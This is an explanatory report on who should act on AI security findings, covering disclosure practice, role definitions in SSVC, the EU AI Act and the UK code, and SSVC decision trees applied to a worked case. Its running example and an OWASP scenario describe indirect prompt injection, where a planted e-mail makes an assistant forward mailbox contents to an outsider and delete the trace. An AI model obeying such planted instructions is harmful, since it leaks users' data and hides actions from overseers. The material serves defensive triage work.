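# Who Should Act on an AI Security Finding: Triage and Responsibility among Model Developers, Deployers and Application Builders

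## AI security findings and the organisations that receive them

An AI security finding is a report that someone can make an AI system break a security or safety policy. An unassessed finding may describe a serious vulnerability, a harmless oddity or a misunderstanding. Triage means deciding whether a finding needs a response and, if so, which response, how soon and from whom. Deciding who should respond rarely takes long for a self-contained program, because the company that wrote it can also repair it. But an AI product usually has several makers. For example, the assistant on a bank's website might run on a model that one firm trained, inside an application that a second firm built, with settings that the bank's own staff chose. A mistake by any of these organisations can give a customer the same bad answer.

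*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems in AI systems, uses "flaw" as the broadest word for what such a report describes. It defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Security specialists have long used the narrower word "vulnerability", and they disagree about how much unwanted model behaviour it covers.

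### The layers of an AI product

The lowest layer of an AI system is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The model developer, the organisation that trained the model, can change the weights by training further. If the developer has released them for download, only the holder of a downloaded copy can change that copy. Serving software, including frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, loads the weights and runs the calculations. The maintainers of each framework write its patches, which take effect only when whoever runs the servers installs them.

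According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), most consumer models reach the public as closed-source APIs, hosted interfaces through which other companies' programs send requests and receive answers. The model developer or a cloud company operates the interface and can limit the rate of requests, filter inputs and outputs, or close an account. The application builder, whose product uses the interface, writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message), chooses the documents the model may consult, connects tools such as search or e-mail, and decides what those tools may do. The deployer, the organisation that runs the product in its own operations, then configures it. In the invented case the deployer is the bank, and its staff decide which mailbox the assistant can open and whether it must ask before it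 sends anything.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) attaches requirements to several of these layers. It requires Developers that offer an API to outside customers to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, it requires "Developers and System Operators" to grant the AI system only the permissions that its function requires. The code defines a Developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so the laboratory that trained the weights and the small firm that wrote a prompt around them are both Developers. This broad definition makes triage harder, because the code does not settle which of them should act on a finding about the product they share.

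### Kinds of finding

Some findings have little to do with AI itself. Frameworks and libraries contain the same kinds of programming errors as other software, and Cattell and colleagues cite published vulnerabilities in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch. The maintainers can fix the code and release a new version.

Prompt injection is harder to trace to a line of code. It occurs when a model follows instructions in text that it should have treated only as data. For example, a stranger might send the bank an e-mail telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the assistant does so while summarising the inbox, the injection has worked. Specialists call this form indirect because the attacker reaches the model through content that somebody else asks it to process. The UK government lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software,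 though the glossary in its code of practice defines neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. The person who types a jailbreak generally wants the forbidden answer, whereas an indirect injection usually harms the assistant's user. Some flaws also transfer, meaning that the same input works on models from several developers, so no single company can fully resolve them.

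Poisoning happens earlier in a model's life, when an attacker plants malicious material in its training data or tampers with its weights before a customer downloads them. The UK government warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it asks them to document where their public training data came from and when they obtained it. In its code, the government also asks for cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of files that let a recipient check that the model components are the ones the developer released. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody tampered with the components on the way to the customer, but it cannot reveal data that an attacker corrupted before training.

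"Data leakage" covers two different faults. An attacker may analyse a model's outputs to infer what its training data contained. Or an application may show one customer's records to another because its builder set the access rules incorrectly, and retraining the model would not fix this.

Even a correct label does not determine where a flaw should be fixed. Cattell and colleagues describe a vulnerability in a system made by the security company Proofpoint. An attacker who gathered many examples and the scores the system gave them could train an exploitable copy of the model. The weakness was that the model's outputs revealed information about it, but the mitigation involved limiting the information that the API returned. The problem of the bank's forwarded e-mails could also be addressed in several places. The model developer could train the model to resist such instructions, the application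 builder could remove the forwarding tool, and the bank could disconnect the mailbox immediately.

### From report to publication

The usual procedure for handling a finding comes from conventional software. The *CERT Guide to CVD* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as the process of gathering information from the people who find vulnerabilities, coordinating its exchange among the parties concerned, and disclosing the vulnerabilities and their mitigations to those parties and the public. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It manages the timing of disclosure because publicity can help attackers if the people running the affected systems have no way to protect themselves.

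Drawing on an international standard, CERT/CC divides the process into six phases:

1. Discovery: a finder identifies the vulnerability.
2. Reporting: a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor or, if necessary, a coordinator.
3. Validation and prioritisation: an analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
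5. Public awareness: the public learns of the vulnerability and the remedy.
6. Deployment: those who run affected systems apply the remedy.

The phases of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) do not follow a fixed order. CERT/CC's *Phases of CVD* notes that they can recur within one case, for example because each recipient may need to validate the report independently.

Validating a reported flaw in an AI model is difficult because some errors are normal. As Cattell and colleagues observe, users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the filter's maker, but a report of an easily repeated way around the filter is valuable. Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model or changing its architecture, which takes more work than correcting a few lines of code. Outsiders often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using,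 and they cannot reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it, so a second company that starts its own check late may have nothing left to test.

When a vulnerability is published, it often receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a common identifier that lets, for example, a bank and its software supplier be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, each within its own area, and MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the system, handles disputes. According to Cattell and colleagues, a full entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database also names the affected products in a standard format, classifies the underlying weakness and gives a severity score.

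A CVE record does not prove that a particular installation is in danger. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a developer whose product includes a vulnerable library but never uses the vulnerable part; the product is probably not at risk. A CVE record also does not specify who in the supply chain should act.

The absence of a CVE record proves even less. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but Cattell and colleagues report that no CVE record followed. In 2024 they could name only two CVE records for machine-learning systems themselves, as opposed to supporting software, which were the Proofpoint case and one in which an exploit of a language model let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine (remote code execution). They also found that records were rare for online services, through which most people use AI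 models.

### Names for the parties

Official texts use different names for the organisations involved. CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a set of decision trees for deciding how urgently each party should respond, names parties by their role in the repair. The EU AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, names them by their relation to the market and to the use of a system. The UK code names them according to who creates a system and who embeds it.

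| What the organisation does | SSVC | EU AI Act | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a general-purpose model and puts it on the market | Supplier | Provider | Developer |
| Builds and sells a product on another firm's model | Supplier | Downstream provider | Developer |
| Runs the product in its own operations | Deployer, if it applies the fix | Deployer | System Operator |
| Passes reports between the affected parties | Coordinator | No defined role | No defined role |

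"Deployer" causes the most confusion. In SSVC, a deployer receives, evaluates and applies the remedies that suppliers provide, whereas in the AI Act, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, whether or not it installs anything. If the model developer fixes a flaw by replacing the weights behind its own hosted interface, it both supplies the fix and applies it. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that a cloud provider might act as vendor and deployer at once in this way. The bank is the deployer under the AI Act but has nothing to install. If it ran downloaded weights on its own servers, it would have to replace them itself and would be the deployer under both texts.

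The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity, while CERT/CC's *Other Roles* counts a user who has to install a patch as playing the deployer's role. The classification of contractors also varies. Under the UK code, a firm that installs assistants for banks is a System Operator, a category that expressly includes businesses that embed AI systems for others under contract. CERT/CC would most often treat such a firm as a deployer, but sometimes as a vendor, depending on its contracts. Under the AI Act, it is a deployer only if it uses the system under its own authority.

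ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that follows the UK code closely, partly maps its roles to those in the AI Act. According to the standard, System Operators can be deployers under the Act, and can also be providers if they make changes to the system. A bank that modifies its assistant may therefore be a provider as well as a deployer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

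### Where a finder sends the report

A person who finds a security problem in an AI system seldom knows which organisation developed the model, which built the application and which deployed it. For example, a customer who notices that a bank's assistant has forwarded private e-mails sees the bank's logo on the chat window, but the model's name may not appear anywhere. The customer also can't easily tell whether the model followed planted instructions, a tool had too many permissions, or the bank connected a mailbox that it should never have connected.

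Professional researchers also struggle to work out where to report flaws. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Several times, researchers asked the team where to report flaws that involved more than one developer. Often they needed to report to several places, each with its own form. The forms ranged from 7 fields at one of OpenAI's channels to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Choosing the right address within one company can also be hard, because developers often keep two or three for different kinds of report. The team chose prominent systems and did not count misdirected reports, so its evidence shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

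Developers told the same researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and the user's location, which matters for local law. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most reporting forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Someone who used the model through another company's product may not even know its name.

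A report sent to the wrong organisation could still reach the right one if the recipient forwarded it. The UK government's code asks Developers to tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve and to share test results with them, and asks System Operators to inform End-users in turn. For findings that go the other way, from users to Developers, the code offers only the vulnerability disclosure policy that Developers and System Operators are each supposed to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not share AI flaw reports with other groups by default, and that there is little evidence that developers pass them to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. If a bank's customer reports a flaw to the bank and the cause lies in the model's weights, the model developer will hear of it only if the bank forwards the report to the application builder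 and the builder forwards it to the developer.

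## How triage schemes choose a response

Many organisations decide what to do about a finding, and how soon, by starting from a severity score. The score is most often from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities on a scale up to 10. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as based on traits of the vulnerability that never change, traits that change over time, and traits of the user's environment. CVSS does not recommend an action, so analysts often pick a threshold, such as 7.0, and treat everything above it as urgent. This is little help when many vulnerabilities exceed the threshold at once.

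The scores are also less precise than they look. CVSS's designers meant a score to be accurate to within half a point. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, calculate that if the errors follow a normal distribution, a vulnerability scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being "high" and a 40% chance of being "critical", the band that starts at 9.0. They report that scores are off by 1.5 to 2.5 points in practice. An error of 1.5 points can make a 4.0 indistinguishable from a 6.9, so ranking vulnerabilities within the "medium" band by score is close to ranking them at random.

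The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses more than 1,000 data points, including social media activity and the development of attack tools. Attackers exploit only 2% to 7% of vulnerabilities, according to Al Haddad and colleagues, so a good forecast could save a lot of work. However, EPSS does not consider how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation.

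The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). Each entry names the vendor and product, gives a required action and notes any known use in ransomware campaigns. The catalogue covers a small share of published vulnerabilities. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues drew a sample of 384 vulnerabilities from CISA's data for *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, and 20 of them were in the catalogue. EPSS and KEV both work from CVE identifiers, so neither covers a hosted-assistant flaw that has no identifier.

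A finding's severity score, forecast and catalogued history can all be useful evidence. But they would be the same for the company that writes a patch and the bank that installs it, even though the two have different work to do and different things to lose.

### Stakeholders and their decisions

SSVC gives each kind of organisation its own decision tree, a flowchart in which the answers to a series of questions lead to a recommended response. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Spring and colleagues, who wrote the original report, wanted a method that produced decisions rather than numbers and that a competent non-expert could follow. They rejected neural networks and statistical regression for failing these requirements. They also called their trees hypotheses and asked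 others to test them.

The 2019 report had one tree for "developers" of patches and one for "appliers". CERT/CC now calls them suppliers and deployers and has added trees for coordinators. An organisation's role depends on the software in question. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a company that makes an Android app develops patches for the app but applies patches when Google changes the operating system's interface. Similarly, the firm that built the bank's assistant supplies the assistant, but acts as a deployer when it moves the assistant to a new version of the underlying model.

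Suppliers and deployers also divide their decisions differently. Under CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, suppliers decide separately for each combination of vulnerability and affected product. A deployer decides for each installation whether to apply a particular patch or mitigation, so the bank might treat an assistant that reads customers' e-mail differently from one that only searches the staff handbook.

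Suppliers and deployers choose among the same four responses:

- **Defer:** do nothing at present.
- **Scheduled:** act during regular maintenance, with normal resources.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act sooner than usual. A supplier takes people away from other projects, and a deployer uses the next available opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** use all available resources. A deployer may have to pause its normal operations.

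"Defer" does not mean "never". CERT/CC expects many organisations to resolve deferred vulnerabilities eventually, perhaps within 90 days.

### The decision points

SSVC calls the questions in its trees decision points. Some combine the answers to others.

| Decision point | What the analyst judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Current evidence of an exploit or of attacks | None; public proof of concept; active |
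| Automatable | Whether attackers can reliably automate the attack | No; yes |
| Value density | How rich in resources each attacked system is | Diffuse; concentrated |
| Utility | Automatable and value density combined | Laborious; efficient; super effective |
| Technical impact | How much control or information the attacker gains | Partial; total |
| System exposure | How easily attackers can reach the system | Small; controlled; open |
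| Safety impact | Harm to people, property and the environment | Negligible; marginal; critical; catastrophic |
| Public safety impact | Safety impact reduced to two levels | Minimal; significant |
| Mission impact | Damage to the organisation's own functions | Degraded; crippled; failure of an essential function; mission failure |
| Human impact | Safety and mission impact combined | Low; medium; high; very high |

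**Exploitation** describes only the present. A public proof of concept is usually working attack code that anyone can obtain, but a well-known method of attack also qualifies. "Active" requires shared, reliable evidence that real attackers have used the exploit. In 2019, Spring and colleagues counted hearsay and unshared private evidence as proof of concept. The current definition mentions neither, so it is unclear how a company should classify an attack it has seen only in its own logs.

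**Automatable** concerns the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and triggering it. The answer is "yes" only if an attacker can reliably automate all four. In its guide to SSVC, CISA (2022) says that one effective barrier, such as a required login, is enough for a "no". The login no longer counts as a barrier if a second common vulnerability lets attackers past it.

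**Utility** depends on automation and value density. An attack is rated "super effective" if it can be automated and its target is concentrated, "efficient" if only one of these is true, and "laborious" if neither is. Spring and colleagues list e-mail accounts and most consumer bank accounts as diffuse, and databases and cloud providers as concentrated.

**Technical impact** is total if the attacker can run arbitrary software, obtain an administrator's account or trigger every action that the vulnerable component can perform. The judgement concerns only that component, so complete control of a small component counts as total even if the rest of the system is unaffected.

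**System exposure** is rated open if a system is on the internet and nobody can plausibly restrict access to it. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives web and e-mail servers as examples. Exposure is rated controlled if access restrictions or mitigations are already in place, and small for local programs and tightly controlled networks.

**Safety impact** covers physical, environmental, financial and psychological harm, as well as strain on a system's operators and loss of its safety margins. The worst of these harms sets the level. Public safety impact is minimal if safety impact is negligible, and significant otherwise.

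**Mission impact** concerns the functions an organisation must keep performing during a disruption. Under the 2019 definitions, "degraded" means only non-essential functions are impaired, and "crippled" means activities supporting essential functions have stopped but the essential functions can continue for a time.

**Human impact** is low if safety impact is negligible and the mission is at worst crippled. It is very high if safety impact is catastrophic or the whole mission fails. The published definition gives no level for critical safety impact combined with the failure of one essential function. The lowest sensible rating for that combination is high, because marginal safety impact with the same failure already counts as high.

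No decision point has the value "unknown", so analysts must choose the most reasonable assumption. For an organisation that knows nothing about its own systems, Spring and colleagues suggest assuming open exposure, major safety impact (on their older scale) and crippled support for essential functions. If a search finds no exploit, these defaults lead to scheduled action.

### The supplier and deployer trees

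The supplier's tree uses exploitation, utility, technical impact and public safety impact, whose values can combine in 36 ways. The table gives the usual response for each level of exploitation and public safety impact, followed by the exceptions.

| Exploitation | Minimal public safety impact | Significant public safety impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled. Defer if laborious and partial; out-of-cycle if super effective and total | Out-of-cycle. Scheduled if laborious and partial |
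| Public proof of concept | Scheduled. Out-of-cycle if super effective, or if efficient and total | Immediate. Out-of-cycle if laborious and partial |
| Active | Out-of-cycle. Immediate if super effective | Immediate |

A supplier can defer under only one combination and must fix the problem immediately under 13. It never has to act immediately unless there is at least a public proof of concept, and it cannot wait for regular maintenance once attacks have begun.

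The deployer's tree uses four factors (exploitation, system exposure, automatable and human impact), whose values can combine in 72 ways. Each cell below gives the responses for low, medium, high and very high human impact, in that order (D = defer, S = scheduled, O = out-of-cycle, I = immediate).

| Exploitation | Exposure | Not automatable | Automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small | D, D, S, S | D, S, S, S |
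| None | Controlled | D, S, S, S | S, S, S, S |
| None | Open | D, S, S, S | S, S, S, O |
| Public proof of concept | Small | D, S, S, S | S, S, S, S |
| Public proof of concept | Controlled | D, S, S, S | S, S, S, O |
| Public proof of concept | Open | S, S, S, O | S, S, O, O |
| Active | Small | S, S, O, O | S, O, O, O |
| Active | Controlled | S, S, O, O | O, O, O, O |
| Active | Open | S, O, O, I | O, O, I, I |

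Deployers face far fewer emergencies than suppliers. Only 3 of the 72 combinations call for immediate action, all involving active attacks on an open system. In 42 combinations, the deployer can wait until its regular maintenance.

CERT/CC's explanation of the deployer's tree differs from the tree in two places. The explanation lists utility among the inputs, but the tree uses only automatable, one of utility's two components. According to the explanation, very high human impact leads to an out-of-cycle response even without evidence of exploitation. In the tree, this happens only if the system is open and the attack is automatable.

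CERT/CC offers both trees as examples. Its *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to change the responses to suit their appetite for risk, but advises them to keep the definitions of the decision points so that different teams can compare their reasoning. It also suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too large once it passes 60 combinations, as the deployer's tree does. Because definitions change between versions, CERT/CC asks analysts to record the date of each decision and the version of SSVC they used.

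### Coordinators and CISA's tree

In CERT/CC's triage tree, a coordinator, which neither writes nor installs patches, can decline a report, track it without taking overt action, or coordinate a response. CERT/CC considers whether the report is credible, whether it is already public, whether anyone has contacted the suppliers, how many suppliers there are, whether they are already engaged, and the utility and public safety impact. It declines reports that are already public, or about which nobody has contacted a supplier, unless they involve several suppliers, utility rated "super effective" and significant public safety impact.

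CERT/CC uses a second tree to decide whether to publish information about a vulnerability. It is more likely to publish if attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and less likely if the supplier will probably publish anyway or if there is already plenty of public discussion. A later section covers how coordinators handle AI flaws.

CISA began developing its own tree in 2020 for vulnerabilities that affect American governments and critical infrastructure. It resembles the coordinator's tree because CISA, too, advises organisations whose systems it does not run. CISA's 2022 guide defines four responses:

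- **Track:** no action is needed now, and the organisation should fix the vulnerability within its standard update timeline.
- **Track\*:** the timeline is the same, but the vulnerability may need closer monitoring.
- **Attend:** supervisors should get involved, and the fix should come sooner than usual.
- **Act:** supervisors and leaders should get involved, and the fix should come as soon as possible.

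Exploitation, automatable and technical impact have the same values as in CERT/CC's trees. The fourth input, mission and well-being, combines mission prevalence and public well-being impact. Mission prevalence is "essential" if the vulnerable component directly provides an essential function for at least one organisation, "support" if it only supports such functions for two or more, and "minimal" otherwise. Public well-being impact is "minimal", "material" or "irreversible". Material harm includes injuries and losses likely to bankrupt several people, and CISA's *SSVC Calculator* also lists significant distraction of the operators who keep a system safe.

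The combined value is high if prevalence is essential or harm is irreversible, low if both are minimal, and medium otherwise. The cells below give the responses for low, medium and high values, in that order.

| Exploitation | Automatable | Partial technical impact | Total technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Track, Track, Track | Track, Track, Track\* |
| None | Yes | Track, Track, Attend | Track, Track, Attend |
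| Public proof of concept | No | Track, Track, Track\* | Track, Track\*, Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Yes | Track, Track, Attend | Track, Track\*, Attend |
| Active | No | Track, Track, Attend | Track, Attend, Act |
| Active | Yes | Attend, Attend, Act | Attend, Act, Act |

Half of the 36 combinations lead to Track. Only four lead to Act, and all four involve active exploitation. CISA also records whether a fix or workaround exists and how hard it would be to apply, but this information does not change the response.

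### A mail assistant that leaks

The bank's assistant shows how the trees can give different answers about one finding. A researcher has found that the indirect prompt injection described earlier works on the assistant, which runs on a hosted model: a hidden instruction in an e-mail makes it forward messages from an employee's mailbox to an outsider. Suppose that the application builder has accepted the role of supplier, because it can restrict the forwarding tool, and that the bank is the deployer. The other assumptions are as follows:

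- **Exploitation: public proof of concept.** The researcher has published the e-mail. Even without it, an analyst could argue that indirect prompt injection is a well-known method of attack.
- **Automatable: yes.** An attacker can send the same text to thousands of addresses, and the assistant processes new mail without waiting for an employee.
- **Value density: diffuse.** Each attack reaches one mailbox, so utility is efficient.
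- **Technical impact: total.** Hidden instructions can trigger every action that the assistant can perform.
- **System exposure: open.** The bank has to accept e-mail from strangers.
- **Safety impact: negligible.** Public safety impact is therefore minimal.
- **Mission impact: degraded.** With negligible safety impact, this makes human impact low.

The supplier's tree leads to an out-of-cycle response, so the builder should take people off other projects and release a security patch when it is ready. The deployer's tree leads to a scheduled response, so the bank can install the patch during regular maintenance. The responses differ because total technical impact raises the builder's priority, while the deployer's tree leaves out technical impact and includes the bank's losses, which are modest.

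Now suppose there are credible public reports that criminals are using the e-mail. The bank's response rises from scheduled to out-of-cycle, while the builder's stays out-of-cycle because it was already treating the flaw as urgent.

Several of the assumptions are debatable, and changing them changes the responses:

| Party | Changed assumption | After a public demonstration | After active use |
|---|---|---|---|
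| Builder | None | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Builder | Technical impact is partial | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Builder | Public safety impact is significant | Immediate | Immediate |
| Bank | None | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Bank | Human impact is high | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Bank | Exposure is controlled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Bank | Exposure is controlled and the attack is not automatable | Defer | Scheduled |

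Technical impact would be partial if the hidden instruction could make the assistant forward mail but not use its other tools. Public safety impact could be significant if the builder had more vulnerable customers, such as a refuge whose leaked e-mails would reveal where its residents live. Spring and colleagues expect a supplier to know how people commonly use its software about two steps down the supply chain, and to rate safety impact by the most severe plausible harm. The builder may therefore have to treat the finding as an emergency, while the bank, which uses the same assistant, can wait for its next maintenance window.

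The last two rows show what the bank can achieve before a patch arrives. It could, for example, require an employee to approve every message that the assistant sends. If approval reliably interrupts the attack, exposure falls from open to controlled, but the bank's priority in the table stays the same. The priority falls only if approval also prevents attackers from automating the attack. CERT/CC notes that a deployer whose mitigation lowers the priority to defer may not need the patch. It also warns that mitigations can fail or be temporary. Approval would not protect the bank if employees approved every message without reading it.

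Under CISA's tree, the response to the same finding would be Track after the demonstration and Attend after active use, if the assistant supports no essential functions. If the assistant supported such functions at two or more critical-infrastructure organisations, the responses would be Track\* and Act, respectively. CERT/CC's coordinators would decline the report as described, because it is already public and has neither super effective utility nor significant public safety impact.

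### How consistently people and models assign the values

A tree always gives the same response to the same values, but analysts may choose different values for the same vulnerability. Spring and colleagues tested this on themselves in 2019. Six analysts used the same information sheets to independently assess nine vulnerabilities, including ones in an insulin pump, a bank's mobile app and the web framework Apache Struts. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all the analysts agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

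| Judgement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 |
| Exposure | 0.480 |
| Mission impact | 0.146 |
| Safety impact | 0.116 |
| Path through the applier's tree | 0.295 |
| Path through the developer's tree | 0.226 |

The analysts largely agreed about exploitation and technical impact, for which the information sheets contained fairly direct evidence. They agreed little about safety and mission impact, which depend on how an organisation uses the software. The low figures for whole paths probably overstate the disagreement about responses, because two analysts who differed on one question were counted as disagreeing completely even if they reached the same priority.

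The test was small, and its participants had designed the scheme, so they might agree more than outsiders would. They also did not have to search for evidence, which had caused many of their disagreements in earlier trials. On the other hand, they were using draft definitions. They made about ten changes afterwards, including adding utility, but did not report a repeat of the test in the same report. The kappas therefore do not measure the reliability of SSVC's current definitions. They also do not measure agreement on AI flaws, because all nine cases involved conventional software.

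Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether language models could assign the values instead. They gave 384 real vulnerabilities to ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1, using 12 ways of writing the prompt. They ran every query three times for each of three imaginary organisations, such as a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre, making 165,888 queries in all. For three of the decision points, they compared the models' answers with CISA's published values. CISA does not publish values for mission and well-being, which depend on the organisation, so the researchers assigned their own.

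They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Gemini had the best result on every decision point:

| Decision point | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 |

Prompts with worked examples generally did best. Exploitation was the easiest to judge and the effect on an organisation was the hardest, as with the human analysts. The similarity is only suggestive, because the two studies used different measures and the language models had very little information about the imaginary organisations.

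Small errors added up when the researchers ran the values through CISA's tree. For the high-risk organisation, agreement with the correct responses was barely better than chance, with kappas between 0.06 and 0.10. Only DeepSeek reached "fair" agreement on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. All four models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. Gemini gave about 22,200 correct responses and 11,900 that were too urgent, while the other three gave more overly urgent responses than correct ones. An organisation that followed their advice would spend much of its time on vulnerabilities that could have waited.

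These results are out of date as a guide to what language models can do. The researchers tested four inexpensive models, excluding the premium ones of the time, and all four are several generations old as of late 2026. A follow-up that Al Haddad and colleagues presented in February 2026 reused three of them, all with training data that ended in 2023, and neither study tested a model from 2026. In the follow-up, the models tended to do better on vulnerabilities published after their training data ended than on older ones. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated interim reports in the training data caused errors on the older vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but the newer ones may have been easier to classify.

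### What SSVC takes for granted

SSVC helps an organisation set priorities once it knows its role. In the example of the bank's assistant, the builder was simply assumed to be the supplier, but the model developer could also act as a supplier by retraining the model. If each company thought the other was responsible, neither would start on the supplier's tree, which has no branch for detecting this mistake.

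Spring and colleagues say analysts should assign a vulnerability to the nearest relevant component that somebody can fix as a unit. A faulty function inside an open-source library, for example, belongs to the library, because the library's maintainers issue the patches. This rule works well once someone has found the faulty function. With the mail assistant, however, both the model and the forwarding tool can be changed, and the parties may disagree about which is at fault.

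The supplier's tree also assumes that a fix is possible, since it sets the priority of creating one. The 2019 version of the deployer's tree set priorities whether or not a patch existed, and CERT/CC still lists options for deployers without one, such as shutting down a service, adding security controls or accepting the risk. But a high priority does little to help a bank that cannot change the model and has no setting that would contain the flaw.

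The trees also leave out legal obligations, the cost of developing a patch and the supplier's readiness to distribute it. Spring and colleagues considered all three but dropped them as too vague, too high-level or outside the scope of these decisions. Cost and legal duty may determine which company acts when several could each reduce the same AI flaw, though the three factors may matter little for ordinary software, where the supplier is usually obvious and a patch is usually feasible. An organisation that wants to take cost and legal duty into account has to add its own decision points.

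## Triage schemes adapted to AI flaws

SSVC's questions are easiest to answer when a flaw has a fixed location in the code and an exploit either works or doesn't. Flaws in AI models often have neither property. An independent developer, the security non-profit OWASP and several AI vendors have published their own schemes for rating such flaws. The schemes require different information and can rate the same finding differently.

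### What is hard to judge about a model flaw

Attacks on a model can leave little evidence. A prompt injection needs only some text and actions the assistant already had permission to take, without any malicious program. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, warns that such actions may look legitimate to monitoring systems. In one of its scenarios, an e-mail makes an AI agent (a system that acts through tools with some independence) search an inbox for sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the original e-mail. Investigators might then find the message the agent sent but not the instruction that caused it.

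Any surviving evidence may be spread across several organisations. The company that hosts the model may have the prompts and answers, the application builder may have records of tool use, and the bank has its mail logs. If an attacker jailbreaks downloaded weights on a private computer, nobody else may know. Under SSVC, an analyst who finds no reports of attacks will record "none" or "public proof of concept", even if attacks are under way.

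Models can also respond differently to the same input, so an attack may work only some of the time. Suppose the planted e-mail works on the bank's assistant 2% of the time. A builder who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong and may dismiss the report, but an attacker who sends it to 1,000 mailboxes can expect about 20 leaks. SSVC's definition of an automatable attack leaves unclear whether a 2% success rate is reliable enough to qualify. The rate may also change when the developer updates the model or the builder edits the system prompt, so a useful report gives the version and the number of attempts.

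The impact of a model flaw depends on what the application lets the model do. An injected sentence might spoil a summary in an assistant that only reads the staff handbook, but cause a data breach in one that can send e-mail. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub security advisories, classifies vulnerabilities in software built on large language models (LLMs) by both the defect in the code and the route by which the model's output reaches a component that executes it. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses covers only the defect.

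Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing schemes can distinguish between attacks on LLMs. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity rate them with CVSS, SSVC and two older schemes. They then averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. The scores varied little from attack to attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the existing factors are inadequate for LLMs, especially those with a fixed set of values, as in CVSS.

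Mansour Bahar and Wazan's method may account for some of the similarity, because averaging three answers tends to reduce differences. They checked the method on nine conventional vulnerabilities that already had SSVC values. The models matched 27 of the 36 values, and all four values for only one vulnerability, though Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe the results as closely aligned. They attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. This could explain the two cases where exploitation fell from active to proof of concept, but probably not the three where technical impact fell from total to partial.

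### The AI/LLM tree in the *ssvc* package

A free software package called *ssvc* contains a decision tree for AI flaws. It also includes versions of the CERT/CC and CISA trees, but despite its name, it does not come from either organization. It lists a single collaborator and had 145 weekly downloads at version 0.4.0. Its overview page gives the AI tree's "official source" as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk management framework, which is voluntary guidance on managing AI risks in general.

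The tree's documentation, *AI/LLM Triage*, dates from September 2025. An analyst answers three questions in order:

1. What is the exploitation status: none, proof of concept or active?
2. Which role is affected: deployer, application or user?
3. What type of attack is it? The available types depend on the role.

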